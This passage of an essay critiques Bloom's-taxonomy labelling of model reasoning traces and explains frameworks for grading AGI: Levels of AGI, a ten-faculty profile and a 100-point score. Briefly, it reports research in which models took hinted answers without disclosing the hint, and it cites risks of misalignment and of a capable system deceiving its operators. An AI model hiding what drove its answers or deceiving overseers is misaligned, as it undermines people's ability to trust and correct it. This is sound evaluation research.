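|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 72.6 | 81.6 | 75.2 | 37.8 |
| Understand | 73.2 | 83.3 | 74.7 | 36.5 |
| Apply | 70.2 | 76.5 | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| Analyze | 78.0 | 81.8 | 85.6 | 42.8 |
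| Evaluate | 73.7 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 36.6 |

The Analyze prompt usually scored highest, but scores didn't rise steadily with the level. For Llama 2 70B, the Evaluate prompt was the worst of the five on every dataset. On GSM8K it scored 26.7%, compared with 38.7% for the Remember prompt.

A prompt's name is also a poor guide to what the model does with it. The Remember prompt asks the model to recall similar problems, but in the sample response the model simply multiplies 3 × 3 × 60 to find how many metres a runner covers in a week, which is Apply. The Evaluate prompt tells the model to evaluate critically, but in the sample response the model doesn't catch its own mistake. Asked when a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year will start to make money, it answers 12 years. By then the owner has only recovered the $90, so the profit starts in year 13.

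Moving up the levels until the model accepted its answer scored an average of 49.1% across four models and all four sets, against 50.6% for an ordinary step-by-step prompt. Most of the step-by-step scores come from an earlier paper, so the conditions may differ. Poor self-checking explains part of the gap, as GPT-3.5-turbo judged its own answers correctly only 68.1% of the time. Taking the most common of the five answers did better, at about 56%, but this method doesn't use the order of the levels.

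A majority vote can improve accuracy even when the prompts are identical. If a model is right 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least three of five attempts will be right about 84% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues did not compare their vote with a vote over five attempts at one prompt, or their ascending sequence of prompts with the same prompts in shuffled order, so their results can't be credited to Bloom's levels.

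Grok-3's results in BloomEval look more favourable, though there is little sign that the order of the steps helps. The model solved 71.2% of the 400 upper-level problems with the full Bloom instructions and 55.2% when told only to work step by step. Removing the rules for dividing and ordering the steps lowered the score by only 2.7 points, or about 11 problems, while removing the verb list lowered it by 9.8. Something else in the instructions seems to help, perhaps the reminders to verify and justify.

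### Is a skipped level a fault?

Duan and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem they place at the Evaluate level. Three numbers add up to 6 and multiply to 8, and the solver must prove that at least one of them is 2 or more. Their average is 2, so they can't all be below 2, which completes the proof without using the product. A labeller might find no Apply or Analyze step in this proof, but adding one wouldn't improve it.

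Duan and colleagues accept that using an advanced method on a simple problem may be a sign of mathematical maturity, but they still expect models to normally move up one level at a time. They cite *A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom's Taxonomy* as showing that students must master the lower levels first. But studies of students have not established a strict order, and even if they had, it would be the order in which students learn skills, which can differ from the order in which they use them. A cook, for example, may learn to chop before learning to plan a menu, but plans the menu first when making a dinner.

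The reference solutions move from lower to higher levels because the labelling instructions required the models to arrange them that way and to avoid steps above the problem's level. They therefore can't show whether models move up through the levels without such instructions.

A better argument for writing out every step is that a reader can check the reasoning. A student learning to write proofs may need the missing line, and so may an engineer trying to find where a calculation went wrong. In those cases, skipping a step is a fault in the explanation, even if the reasoning was sound. Whether a step counts as missing depends on the reader, since a professional mathematician needs fewer steps than a student.

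Researchers who only want to describe traces can label the steps without ranking the labels. *TRACES* (2026) labels steps so that a model can stop reasoning earlier. The researchers had a model suggest names for the steps in sample traces, then merged similar names by hand into 13 or 14 types, such as restating the problem. Since the types have no rank, a model that returns to a type it used earlier hasn't moved down a level.

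### Does the trace show how the model got its answer?

BloomEval also checks whether solutions mention the concepts a problem requires, and two models mentioned only 26.5% and 30% of the most detailed concepts. Duan and colleagues caution that this needn't be a failure, because models may use such knowledge without writing it down. Models might likewise perform an Apply or Analyze step that their written solutions leave out.

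The results also depend on which text the researchers label. In the trace-profiling study, Evaluate made up 18.8% of the steps in the reasoning traces but 5.4% in the final written solutions, where Remember and Apply accounted for nearly three quarters. OpenAI hides the raw traces of o1-mini and o3, so outsiders can label only their visible output. These two models had the highest jump rates in correct answers, possibly because that output is condensed. But o4-mini's traces are hidden too, and its rate was only 8.2%.

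A trace can also contain steps that didn't produce the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, a labeller could find a plausible sequence of Understand, Apply and Analyze steps leading to an answer that the model had taken from the hint. Both models are among the 14 in BloomEval. Newer models may disclose more, but a labeller can't tell from the trace alone whether they have.

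Instructions also change what a model writes. Grok-3's jump rate on the 400 problems fell from 45.3% when it was told to work step by step to 15.6% when it was given the full Bloom instructions. Its accuracy rose with the Bloom instructions, so they may have changed how it solved the problems. They may also have led it to write "recall", "apply" and "analyze" in the expected places.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing a trace and letting the model continue from there. If they delete the Evaluate steps from 100 traces and 95 of the answers stay the same, the checking rarely affected the result. If they put a wrong number into an Apply step and the final answer changes to match, the model was relying on that step. Neither of the 2026 studies includes such a test, so their labels are evidence of how models write out solutions, but only indirect evidence of how models find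 them.

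## What does each of the Levels of AGI require?

In Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues grade a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people who have the skill, and generality, which is the range of tasks where it does that well. This avoids a problem with Bloom's levels, which require the grader to establish what kind of thinking produced an answer. Neither the question nor the reasoning trace shows that reliably.

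"Levels of AGI" first appeared in November 2023 and was presented at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in July 2024. A revision in September 2025 renamed one level but kept systems at the levels they were assigned in September 2023.

### Four definitions and six principles

In *Levels of AGI*, a summary for general readers, Morris (2024) guesses that 100 AI experts would give 100 related but different definitions of AGI. She and her colleagues reviewed nine definitions and drew six principles from them. Four of the nine show most clearly where the principles came from.

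Morris and colleagues' first principle is to define AGI by capabilities, not processes, so a system can qualify without thinking as people do or being conscious. They treat what machines can do as separate from whether machines can think, and focus on capabilities because these are easier to measure and matter more for a system's effects on the world. Whether machines can think was the question behind Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people who exchange text with it can't tell it from a human. Morris and colleagues object that the test often shows how easy people are to fool.

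Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that leading language models were already AGI because they could attempt so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues agree that generality matters, but they also require performance, because a model that attempts mathematics and often gets it wrong isn't yet good enough at it.

In 2015, Murray Shanahan defined AGI as AI that isn't specialised but can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. This is close to the third principle, which concerns cognitive and metacognitive tasks. The metacognitive ones include learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help and modelling what other people think. Learning is included because developers can't prepare a system for every use in advance. Physical tasks aren't required. They would make a system more general, but robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, and Morris and colleagues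 don't think an AGI needs a body.

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like this definition's focus on results, but a system can't replace workers until it is deployed, and laws or safety concerns may prevent that even if it can do the work. They therefore require only a demonstration that a system can do the tasks, whether or not it is deployed. The charter's definition also leaves out abilities with no obvious economic value, such as artistic creativity. Their fifth principle, ecological validity, calls for tests that resemble real tasks people value, for economic or other reasons, even when these are harder to score than the usual benchmarks.

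The last principle is to define a path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. Researchers can then attach tests and risks to each level and see how rival definitions of AGI relate. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition corresponds to the lowest general level that counts as AI, while OpenAI's corresponds to a much higher one. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI, which lies between the two, best fits what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

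### From No AI to Superhuman

The table gives the performance each level requires, with examples from Morris and colleagues. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
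| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant; detectors of toxic comments; language models on some tasks, such as short essays and simple code | not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
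| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games), Stockfish (chess) | not yet achieved; would be artificial superintelligence |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until the revision renamed it "Exceptional", and older papers such as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) use the old name. Google DeepMind was already using the new name by April 2025, when *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) treated "Exceptional AGI" as the most capable kind of system its safety plan had to cover. The threshold is the same under both names.

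Level 0 is for systems that aren't AI, regardless of how well they perform. A calculator is better at arithmetic than every human, so it would be at Level 5 if only results counted, but it is at Level 0 because it isn't AI. Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, can handle a wide variety of work, but it is at Level 0 because people do that work. Both placements depend on how the work gets done, which graders are supposed to ignore under the first principle. This does little harm in practice, but it means that the performance scale starts at Level 1.

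At Level 1, called Emerging, a system is compared with an unskilled person. One example is SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that could follow typed instructions to move toy blocks in a simulated world. But the level also has to cover systems that perform well above an unskilled person and still below the median skilled person. A translation system that outperforms 40% of people who can translate between two languages is only Emerging, although it is far better than someone who speaks just one of them.

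At Levels 2 to 4, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues don't always keep to this standard. They put DALL-E 2 at Level 3 because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But most people can't draw well, so this is weak evidence of where the system would rank among people who can.

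"Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2 below Level 4 because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced unreadable text. In practice, the paper adds, the system might be only Competent, since many users couldn't write prompts that produced its best results. A rating based on potential can therefore be higher than the performance users actually get.

Deep Blue and AlphaGo are below Level 5, probably because they lost games to the champions they beat. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½ in 1997, and AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol in 2016. Stockfish is at Level 5, and no human player has a realistic chance in a match against it today. AlphaFold is also at Level 5 because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists can.

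Morris and colleagues' superhuman level also includes tasks that no human can do. They suggest that a superintelligence might decode thoughts from brain signals or talk with animals. Percentiles can't measure performance on such tasks, because there are no human scores to compare with. The placements in the table are all estimates, since nobody has given the same tasks to both a sample of skilled adults and each of these systems.

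### A general rating is a minimum

To earn a general rating, a system must reach the required performance on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. A Competent AGI, for example, must be at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks but could be Superhuman at a few.

Suppose a test covers ten tasks and "most" means nine. Morris and colleagues specify neither the tasks nor the number. One system reaches the 99th percentile on five tasks, the 55th on four and the 20th on the last. Another reaches the 55th percentile on nine tasks and the 20th on the last. Both are Competent AGI, although the first is far more useful for half the tasks. If the first system slipped from the 55th to the 45th percentile on one task, it would meet the standard on only eight and drop to Emerging AGI, even with five scores at the 99th percentile.

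This is why the language models of 2023 were only Emerging AGI. They could write short essays and simple programs at the Competent level or better, but they were weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) similarly describe generality as a floor with spikes above it. They warn that the spikes, and the valleys between them, may have serious consequences for society.

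A general rating is therefore a rough guarantee about most tasks, not a description of the system's best work. It is a poor guide to danger because one very strong skill can be enough to do harm. In the original paper, Morris and colleagues gave the example of a system that learns a lot of chemical engineering before it learns to reason well about ethics. They recommended that developers publish the mixture of performance levels behind a rating.

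The division into narrow and general is also crude. Lassiter and Bent report an objection by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who think that generality should have degrees and propose five levels of it for AI agents. A system that did 40 out of 100 tasks at the Expert level would be hard to place in Morris and colleagues' table. It would fall well short of general, but calling it narrow would group it with Grammarly. The table has five levels of performance above No AI, but it doesn't show progress from one task to nearly all of them.

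### Autonomy is a separate choice

Autonomy is how much a system does without human direction. Morris and colleagues give it its own six-level scale:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability that unlocks it | Risks it introduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | a person does everything | sketching with a pencil | none needed | those that already exist |
| 1: Tool | a person controls the task and hands over routine parts | checking grammar | possibly Emerging Narrow AI; probably Competent Narrow AI | loss of skills; disruption of industries |
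| 2: Consultant | the AI has a substantial role, but only when asked | summarizing documents | possibly Competent Narrow AI; probably Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | too much trust; radicalization; targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | person and AI work as equals | training with a chess program | possibly Emerging AGI; probably Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | treating the AI as a person; rapid social change |
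| 4: Expert | the AI leads; a person guides it or does parts of the work | research on protein folding | possibly Exceptional Narrow AI; probably Expert AGI | mass loss of jobs; widespread boredom; a decline in humans' sense of being exceptional |
| 5: Agent | the AI works on its own | a fully autonomous personal assistant | probably Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | misalignment; concentration of power |

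(Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers or users didn't intend.)

A capability level unlocks an autonomy level when people could successfully use AI at that level of autonomy and would be likely to adopt it. Narrow systems generally need higher performance than general ones to unlock the same autonomy level. For instance, an Emerging AGI is probably good enough to act as a consultant, while a narrow system should be Expert to fill that role. Morris and colleagues explain that general systems perform unevenly across tasks, so an Emerging AGI may already be Competent or Expert at the task a user needs.

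Unlocking is a prediction about what will work, and a company can grant more autonomy than the table recommends. In 2023, Morris and colleagues considered Level 5 autonomy not yet unlocked. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* reports that by the end of 2024, Microsoft had announced autonomous agents for its business software and Salesforce was aiming for a billion agents within a year. If companies deploy agents before they are capable enough, the agents may work unsupervised and often fail.

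People don't have to use all the autonomy that a system's capability allows. Morris and colleagues recommend using no AI at all in some situations. Even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, a learner would still need an ordinary car for lessons and the driving test, and some people would drive for pleasure.

Changing an AI system's autonomy level doesn't change its capability level. Suppose a hospital's AI misreads 200 of 10,000 scans. If a doctor reviews every reading and catches three quarters of the mistakes, 50 reach patients. If the hospital drops the review, all 200 do, even though the AI reads scans just as well as before.

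Tools can raise a system's performance, whereas letting it send its answers without approval doesn't make them more accurate. For example, a language model with a calculator may reach a higher level at arithmetic than the same model without one. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, and accept that its measured intelligence then depends on the harness.

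The two scales aren't completely independent, however. An AI that works alone has to recognise when it should consult a person, which is a metacognitive ability that counts toward generality. Morris and colleagues also assume that a system at Level 5 autonomy stays aligned without constant oversight. That is demanding, and a system could reach a high percentile on most tasks without doing it.

"Levels of AGI" also describes how risks change with capability. It predicts that below Expert AGI, most harm will come from people who misuse AI or cause accidents with it. Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could displace workers in many industries. Exceptional AGI and superintelligence raise the most serious concerns, such as a system that can outperform its operators and deceives them to reach a badly specified goal. Rapid movement between levels could also be dangerous if regulation and diplomacy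 can't keep up, or if the first country to build a superintelligence gains a large military advantage.

### How well, not what kind of thinking

In Bloom's taxonomy, writing a short essay usually belongs at Create, the top level, and correcting grammar by familiar rules belongs at Apply. Morris and colleagues' table reverses this order, placing language models at Level 2 for short essays and Grammarly at Level 3. The orders differ because Bloom's levels classify the task, while the Levels of AGI rate the system's results, so a system could be Superhuman at a Remember task and Emerging at a Create task.

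The order of the performance levels is much less open to doubt than the order of Bloom's levels, because percentiles on a single task are ordered by definition. General ratings are also ordered, because a system that is Expert on most tasks must also be Competent on most of them, as long as the tasks and the people it is compared with stay the same.

The drawback is that a level gives little information about a system's particular weaknesses. A teacher who knows that a student does well at Apply but badly at Analyze has some idea of what to teach next, whereas a developer who knows only that a model is Emerging AGI doesn't know whether to work on its memory or its reasoning. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, try to supply this information by comparing systems with people on separate faculties. One could do the same with Bloom's levels and report, for example, that a model is Expert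 at Apply tasks and Competent at Analyze tasks, if labellers could agree on which tasks were which.

### Can equal scores hide different abilities?

For practical purposes, there is a strong case for judging AI systems by their capabilities and not their processes. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a machine understands or is conscious, but they can check whether it predicts a protein's shape correctly. Someone who needs the shape can use a correct prediction however the system arrived at it. Burnell and colleagues add that ignoring mechanisms avoids committing researchers to one way of building AI. A definition that required human-like processes could exclude a machine that did everything people do but in a different way.

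Critics think Levels of AGI leaves out what matters most. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) objects that Levels of AGI measures what a system can do and treats the mechanisms as secondary. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that intelligence consists in the process of attempting, failing and revising. They call two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if their processes also match on seven measurable features. By that standard, the levels can establish only weak equivalence. For example, an employer would have good reason to distinguish a programmer who copied working code from one who arrived at the same code by finding and fixing three mistakes.

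Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, its score no longer measures its memory. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the term "capability contortions" for the wider pattern, in which a system uses its strengths to compensate for deep weaknesses. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories may be given its whole history to reread each time. It will seem to remember until the history is too long for its context window.

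A defender of the capabilities principle can answer that more tests would expose these differences. Researchers can turn off the internet, lengthen the history or ask the copying programmer to fix an unfamiliar bug, and each of these still tests what a system can do. If two systems did equally well on every possible task, the difference between their processes might be philosophically interesting, but it would be hard to call it a difference in capability.

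I find no flaw in that answer as a point about definitions, but nobody can run every possible test.

 

Suppose two systems both score 95% on 1,000 addition problems with up to six digits. One carries out the procedure taught in schools, and the other relies on patterns that hold only for numbers of the lengths it saw in training. On twelve-digit problems, the first may do nearly as well while the second fails almost every time. This difference could not be predicted from their equal scores, but someone who knew how each system worked could have predicted it. A general rating is meant to cover many tasks that nobody has tested, so evidence about processes can help show whether the rating is justified, even if the definition leaves processes out.

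It is hard to define reasoning without referring to the process behind it. Burnell and colleagues intend to stay neutral about mechanisms, yet they write that automatic pattern matching typically wouldn't count as reasoning. A correct answer alone isn't enough to tell whether a system reasoned or matched patterns. Morris and colleagues leave some room for evidence about processes, since they expect that the way people define and measure progress toward AGI might change as interpretability research reveals more about how models work.

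## How would a system be placed on one of the Levels of AGI?

Morris and colleagues defined the Levels of AGI without proposing a test for them. They thought developing one was too complex for a single paper and wanted people from many organizations and disciplines to take part, so their own placements of systems are only approximate. An evaluator who wants a firmer placement has to decide which tasks to use, how many a system must pass, which (if any) are compulsory, which tools to allow, and who counts as a skilled adult. Any of these choices can change a system's level, even if its answers stay the same.

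### How many tasks must a system pass?

Suppose an evaluator gives a system ten tasks and compares each result with those of adults who have the skill. The system reaches these percentiles:

99, 97, 95, 93, 92, 91, 75, 60, 52, 20

Six of these are at or above the 90th percentile, which is the threshold for Expert, and nine are at or above the 50th, the threshold for Competent. The system's level then depends on the share of tasks it must pass:

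| Required share | Expert: 6 of 10 tasks | Competent: 9 of 10 tasks | General rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | pass | pass | Expert |
| At least 90% | fail | pass | Competent |
| All | fail | fail | Emerging |

Morris and colleagues give some support to each of these rules. They say that, for practical purposes, one can assume a system has reached a level if it passes the majority of the tasks. They also expect the required share to be very high, and mention 90% as a possible rule. They add that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that it is not an AGI at some level. Taken literally, that would require a system to pass every such task. They probably don't intend this strictest rule, since they point out that people also perform unevenly and still count as generally intelligent. But the other two rules still give ratings a whole level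 apart.

Under the 90% rule, the placement can also depend on one score, so a drop from the 52nd percentile to the 49th on a single task can lower the system to Emerging. Differences this small are hard to measure. If the evaluator compares the system with 100 randomly chosen skilled people, the 52nd percentile has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 people for that task alone.

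### Generality by degrees

The rating changes so abruptly partly because Morris and colleagues treat every system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* instead treats generality as a matter of degree, ranging from agents built for specific tasks to general-purpose agents that can move between domains. Agents at the lower levels can sense their environment and act on it but may be confined to one domain. Agents in the middle of the range can plan and pursue goals over several rounds of action.

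Grading generality makes sense, but planning over several rounds is a doubtful sign of it. A chess program plans many moves ahead but can only play chess. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the complexity of an agent's goals separately from its generality, and planning seems to fit better under goal complexity.

Morris and colleagues' own definition suggests a more direct measure, because it makes generality a range of tasks, and a range can have any size. For the system above, an evaluator could report:

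| Performance | Share of tasks on which the system reaches it |
|---|---|
| Emerging or better | 100% |
| Competent or better | 90% |
| Expert or better | 60% |
| Exceptional or better | 10% |

(The first row assumes that someone at the 20th percentile of skilled adults does at least as well as an unskilled person.)

Reporting the share of tasks at each level requires no pass mark for generality. If the score at the 52nd percentile slips to the 49th, the share at Competent falls from 90% to 80%, which describes the change better than saying the system lost a whole level. A law that applies to "Competent AGI" would still need a cutoff, but lawmakers could choose it openly. But the shares don't show which tasks the system failed, and they depend on how the evaluator divided the work into tasks.

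### Which tasks count, and with what tools?

Two evaluators can agree about everything a system can do and still place it at different levels because they divide the tasks differently. Suppose the task at the 20th percentile was mathematics. A second evaluator splits it into arithmetic, algebra and geometry, and finds the system at the 20th percentile on each. There are now 12 tasks. Six of them, exactly half, reach the Expert threshold, so under the first rule the system drops from Expert to Competent. Nine of them, or 75%, reach the Competent threshold, so under the 90% rule it drops from Competent to Emerging.

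Morris and colleagues want the tasks to cover a range of areas, including language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning and creativity. They don't say how many tasks each area should have. They favour open-ended and interactive tasks, even though these may need human judges. They also lean toward including dangerous skills such as deception and advanced biochemistry, because most of these have good uses too. A public test of such skills could help someone train a harmful system, a problem they regard as unsolved.

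Nobody can list every task that a general system might do, so *Levels of AGI* proposes a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks. The additions make it harder for developers to prepare a system for the test. But a system could lose a level because the test grew, so each rating would have to include the version of the test used.

Morris and colleagues also ask whether some tasks should be compulsory, especially metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. If that task were compulsory and the system in the example scored at the 20th percentile on it, the system would be Emerging under all three rules. There is a good argument for making it compulsory, because they call metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality, and strong results in nine other tasks can't make up for a missing prerequisite.

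"Levels of AGI" considers whether the people an AI system is compared with should have tools. It argues that a person driving without any modern safety aids is not the most informative comparison for judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough, because the real alternative is a driver who has some of those aids. Burnell and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, want people to have the same tools as the AI system.

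Giving people and the system the same tools is fair, but it can erase the differences that a percentile is supposed to measure. If everyone with a calculator gets every sum right, a system that does the same outperforms nobody. An evaluator who wants to compare skill at arithmetic should therefore withhold calculators from both the people and the system. For a task such as preparing a company's accounts, it makes more sense to allow the tools that accountants normally use.

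### Skilled adults or all adults?

A percentile also depends on who is in the comparison group. For example, if 5% of adults can read a particular foreign language, and all of them outperform everyone who can't, the median reader does better than the 95% who can't read it and half of the 5% who can. That reader is at the 50th percentile of people who can read the language, but at the 97.5th percentile of all adults (95 + 2.5).

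The same calculation gives the other thresholds:

| Level | Percentile of skilled adults | Percentile of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50 | 97.5 |
| Expert | 90 | 99.5 |
| Exceptional | 99 | 99.95 |

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. If 5% of adults have a skill, a system at the 96th percentile of all adults outperforms the 95% who lack it but only a fifth of those who have it. That puts it at the 20th percentile of skilled adults, so it is rated Emerging, not Expert.

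In the 2023 framework, Morris and colleagues choose a comparison group for each task, consisting of adults with the relevant skill. In the 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues use one group for all tasks, a representative sample of adults who have completed upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They want to capture the wide range of human ability, as well as knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only as adults and through schooling. The 50th percentile therefore means something different in each framework, although Google DeepMind published both and Morris worked on both.

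The better comparison group depends on the task. Almost everyone can pay attention or remember a conversation, so a broad sample works well for those skills. For a specialised skill, a broad sample contains too few skilled people to compare with. If 5% of a sample of 1,000 can read the language, the evaluator has 50 skilled people, and the top 1% of them is less than one person, which is too few to separate an Exceptional system from an Expert one.

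Comparing a system with skilled adults requires deciding who counts as skilled. If the group includes people who have studied a language for one year, its median falls, and a translation system can move from Emerging to Competent without translating any better. Requiring people to be literate and fluent in English is a clear enough rule for writing in general, but it's less helpful for poetry or contracts.

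### A profile of ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by not combining the results into one level. Their framework divides cognition into ten faculties, drawn from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. The last two in the table are composites that use several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | taking in and interpreting images, sound and text |
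| Generation | producing text, speech, movements or actions on a computer |
| Attention | focusing on what matters, and noticing when something else needs a response |
| Learning | acquiring knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | storing and retrieving information over time, and discarding what is out of date |
| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
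| Executive functions | planning, holding back impulses, and switching between ways of thinking |
| Problem solving | finding effective solutions to problems in a particular domain |
| Social cognition | interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

An evaluation begins with many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty as far as possible, so that a failure shows where the weakness is. They should stay private, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Some should be easy for people, because AI systems sometimes fail at such tasks. The formats should vary, since format alone can affect how well a system does.

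The human sample then does the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The evaluator combines each person's results, and the system's, into one score per faculty. The simplest method is to add up the results, but item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for each item's difficulty, may be more informative. Finally, the evaluator calculates the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty.

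The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe three patterns it might show. A system below the median on at least one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further checks because no practical sample covers the full extent of human ability.

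Like the strictest rule in the first example, the second and third patterns require a system to reach the threshold on every faculty. If the ten percentiles in that example were scores on the ten faculties, the system would show the first pattern, even though six of its scores are above 90.

The second pattern is also harder to achieve than "above the median" suggests. A person has a 1 in 2 chance of being above the median on any one faculty, so if the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above it on all ten. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real share would be larger, but most people would still fail. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as matching the abilities of at least half the sample, which is true of each faculty separately but doesn't mean that half the people are worse than the system at everything.

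They name three sources of uncertainty in a profile. First, the tasks may be poor, for example because the prompts are badly written or the tasks are too similar. Second, the tasks may fail to measure the intended faculty, or measure only whether the system has seen the answers. Third, the same system can get very different results when it repeats a task, especially a complex one with many steps.

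Repeating the test reduces only the last source. If a system completes a long task half the time, a single attempt gives a success rate of either 0% or 100%, while 100 attempts will usually give a rate within 10 points of 50%. If a memory test is flawed, a thousand attempts will give a precise score, but that score still won't measure memory.

The framework is still mostly a plan, and its published profiles show hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and are working with academics to fill them. They think a system that can't plan will probably struggle with long tasks, but accept that researchers have yet to show how each faculty affects practical work. A profile leaves out how fast a system is and how willing it is to take risks. They say people should test a system on a particular job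 before using it for that job.

### One score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and 31 co-authors, instead adds up a system's scores in ten domains. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many different tests correlate. Each domain contributes up to 10 points, and a system with 100 points is an AGI.

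They give GPT-4, released in 2023, a total of 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, a total of 57%:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
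| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain is divided into smaller abilities with their own points. In memory retrieval, for instance, a system can get up to 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently and up to 4 for not making things up. Both models got 4 points for fluency and none for not making things up. In memory storage, the sample questions require a system to repeat an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, or to describe the main conflict in a film it saw the previous weekend.

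GPT-5's score of 57% reflects graders' judgments of whether it can do the tasks described to them, not the percentage of people it outperforms. The graders don't test a sample of people for comparison. Full marks would require mastery of everything the tests cover, which Hendrycks and his co-authors say is more than having a college degree. Many educated adults would presumably score below 100%, but without a human baseline nobody knows by how much. Burnell and colleagues cite this work among the efforts that lack robust comparisons with people.

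However, the method is much cheaper because it doesn't require recruiting thousands of people. It describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time, but this means two graders may arrive at different totals for the same system.

The two sets of ten also overlap only partly. Hendrycks and his co-authors make speed a full domain with the same weight as reasoning, so a developer could raise a system's AGI score by running it on faster machines. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on the hardware and the network. They also have a category each for attention, metacognition and social cognition, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors spread social skills over several domains.

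### What a sum hides

Adding up domain scores lets strength in one domain make up for the complete absence of another. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system could score 90% with zero for long-term memory storage, and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. The paper compares intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, which a sum can't represent. It weights the domains equally to emphasize breadth, accepts that other weights could be reasonable, and recommends publishing the ten scores along with the total.

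Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that equal weights are themselves a strong claim, because a slow system can still learn over time while a system that retains nothing can't build on experience. The proposed remedy is to weight each domain by how central it is to intelligence:

weight = λ × (link with general ability) + (1 − λ) × (importance to other abilities)

The first part comes from studies of people and measures how closely performance in a domain correlates with general ability. The second is a judgement about which abilities other abilities depend on. Reynolds varies λ from 0.6 to 0.9 and reports the range of scores to show how much the choice of λ affects them.

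As an illustration, Reynolds gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and to mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to visual and to auditory processing, 7% each to memory storage and to memory retrieval, and 6% to speed. If we apply these weights to the scores above, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to about 64%, and GPT-4's from 27% to about 30%. For instance, GPT-5's 9 out of 10 points for knowledge become 0.9 × 13 = 11.7.

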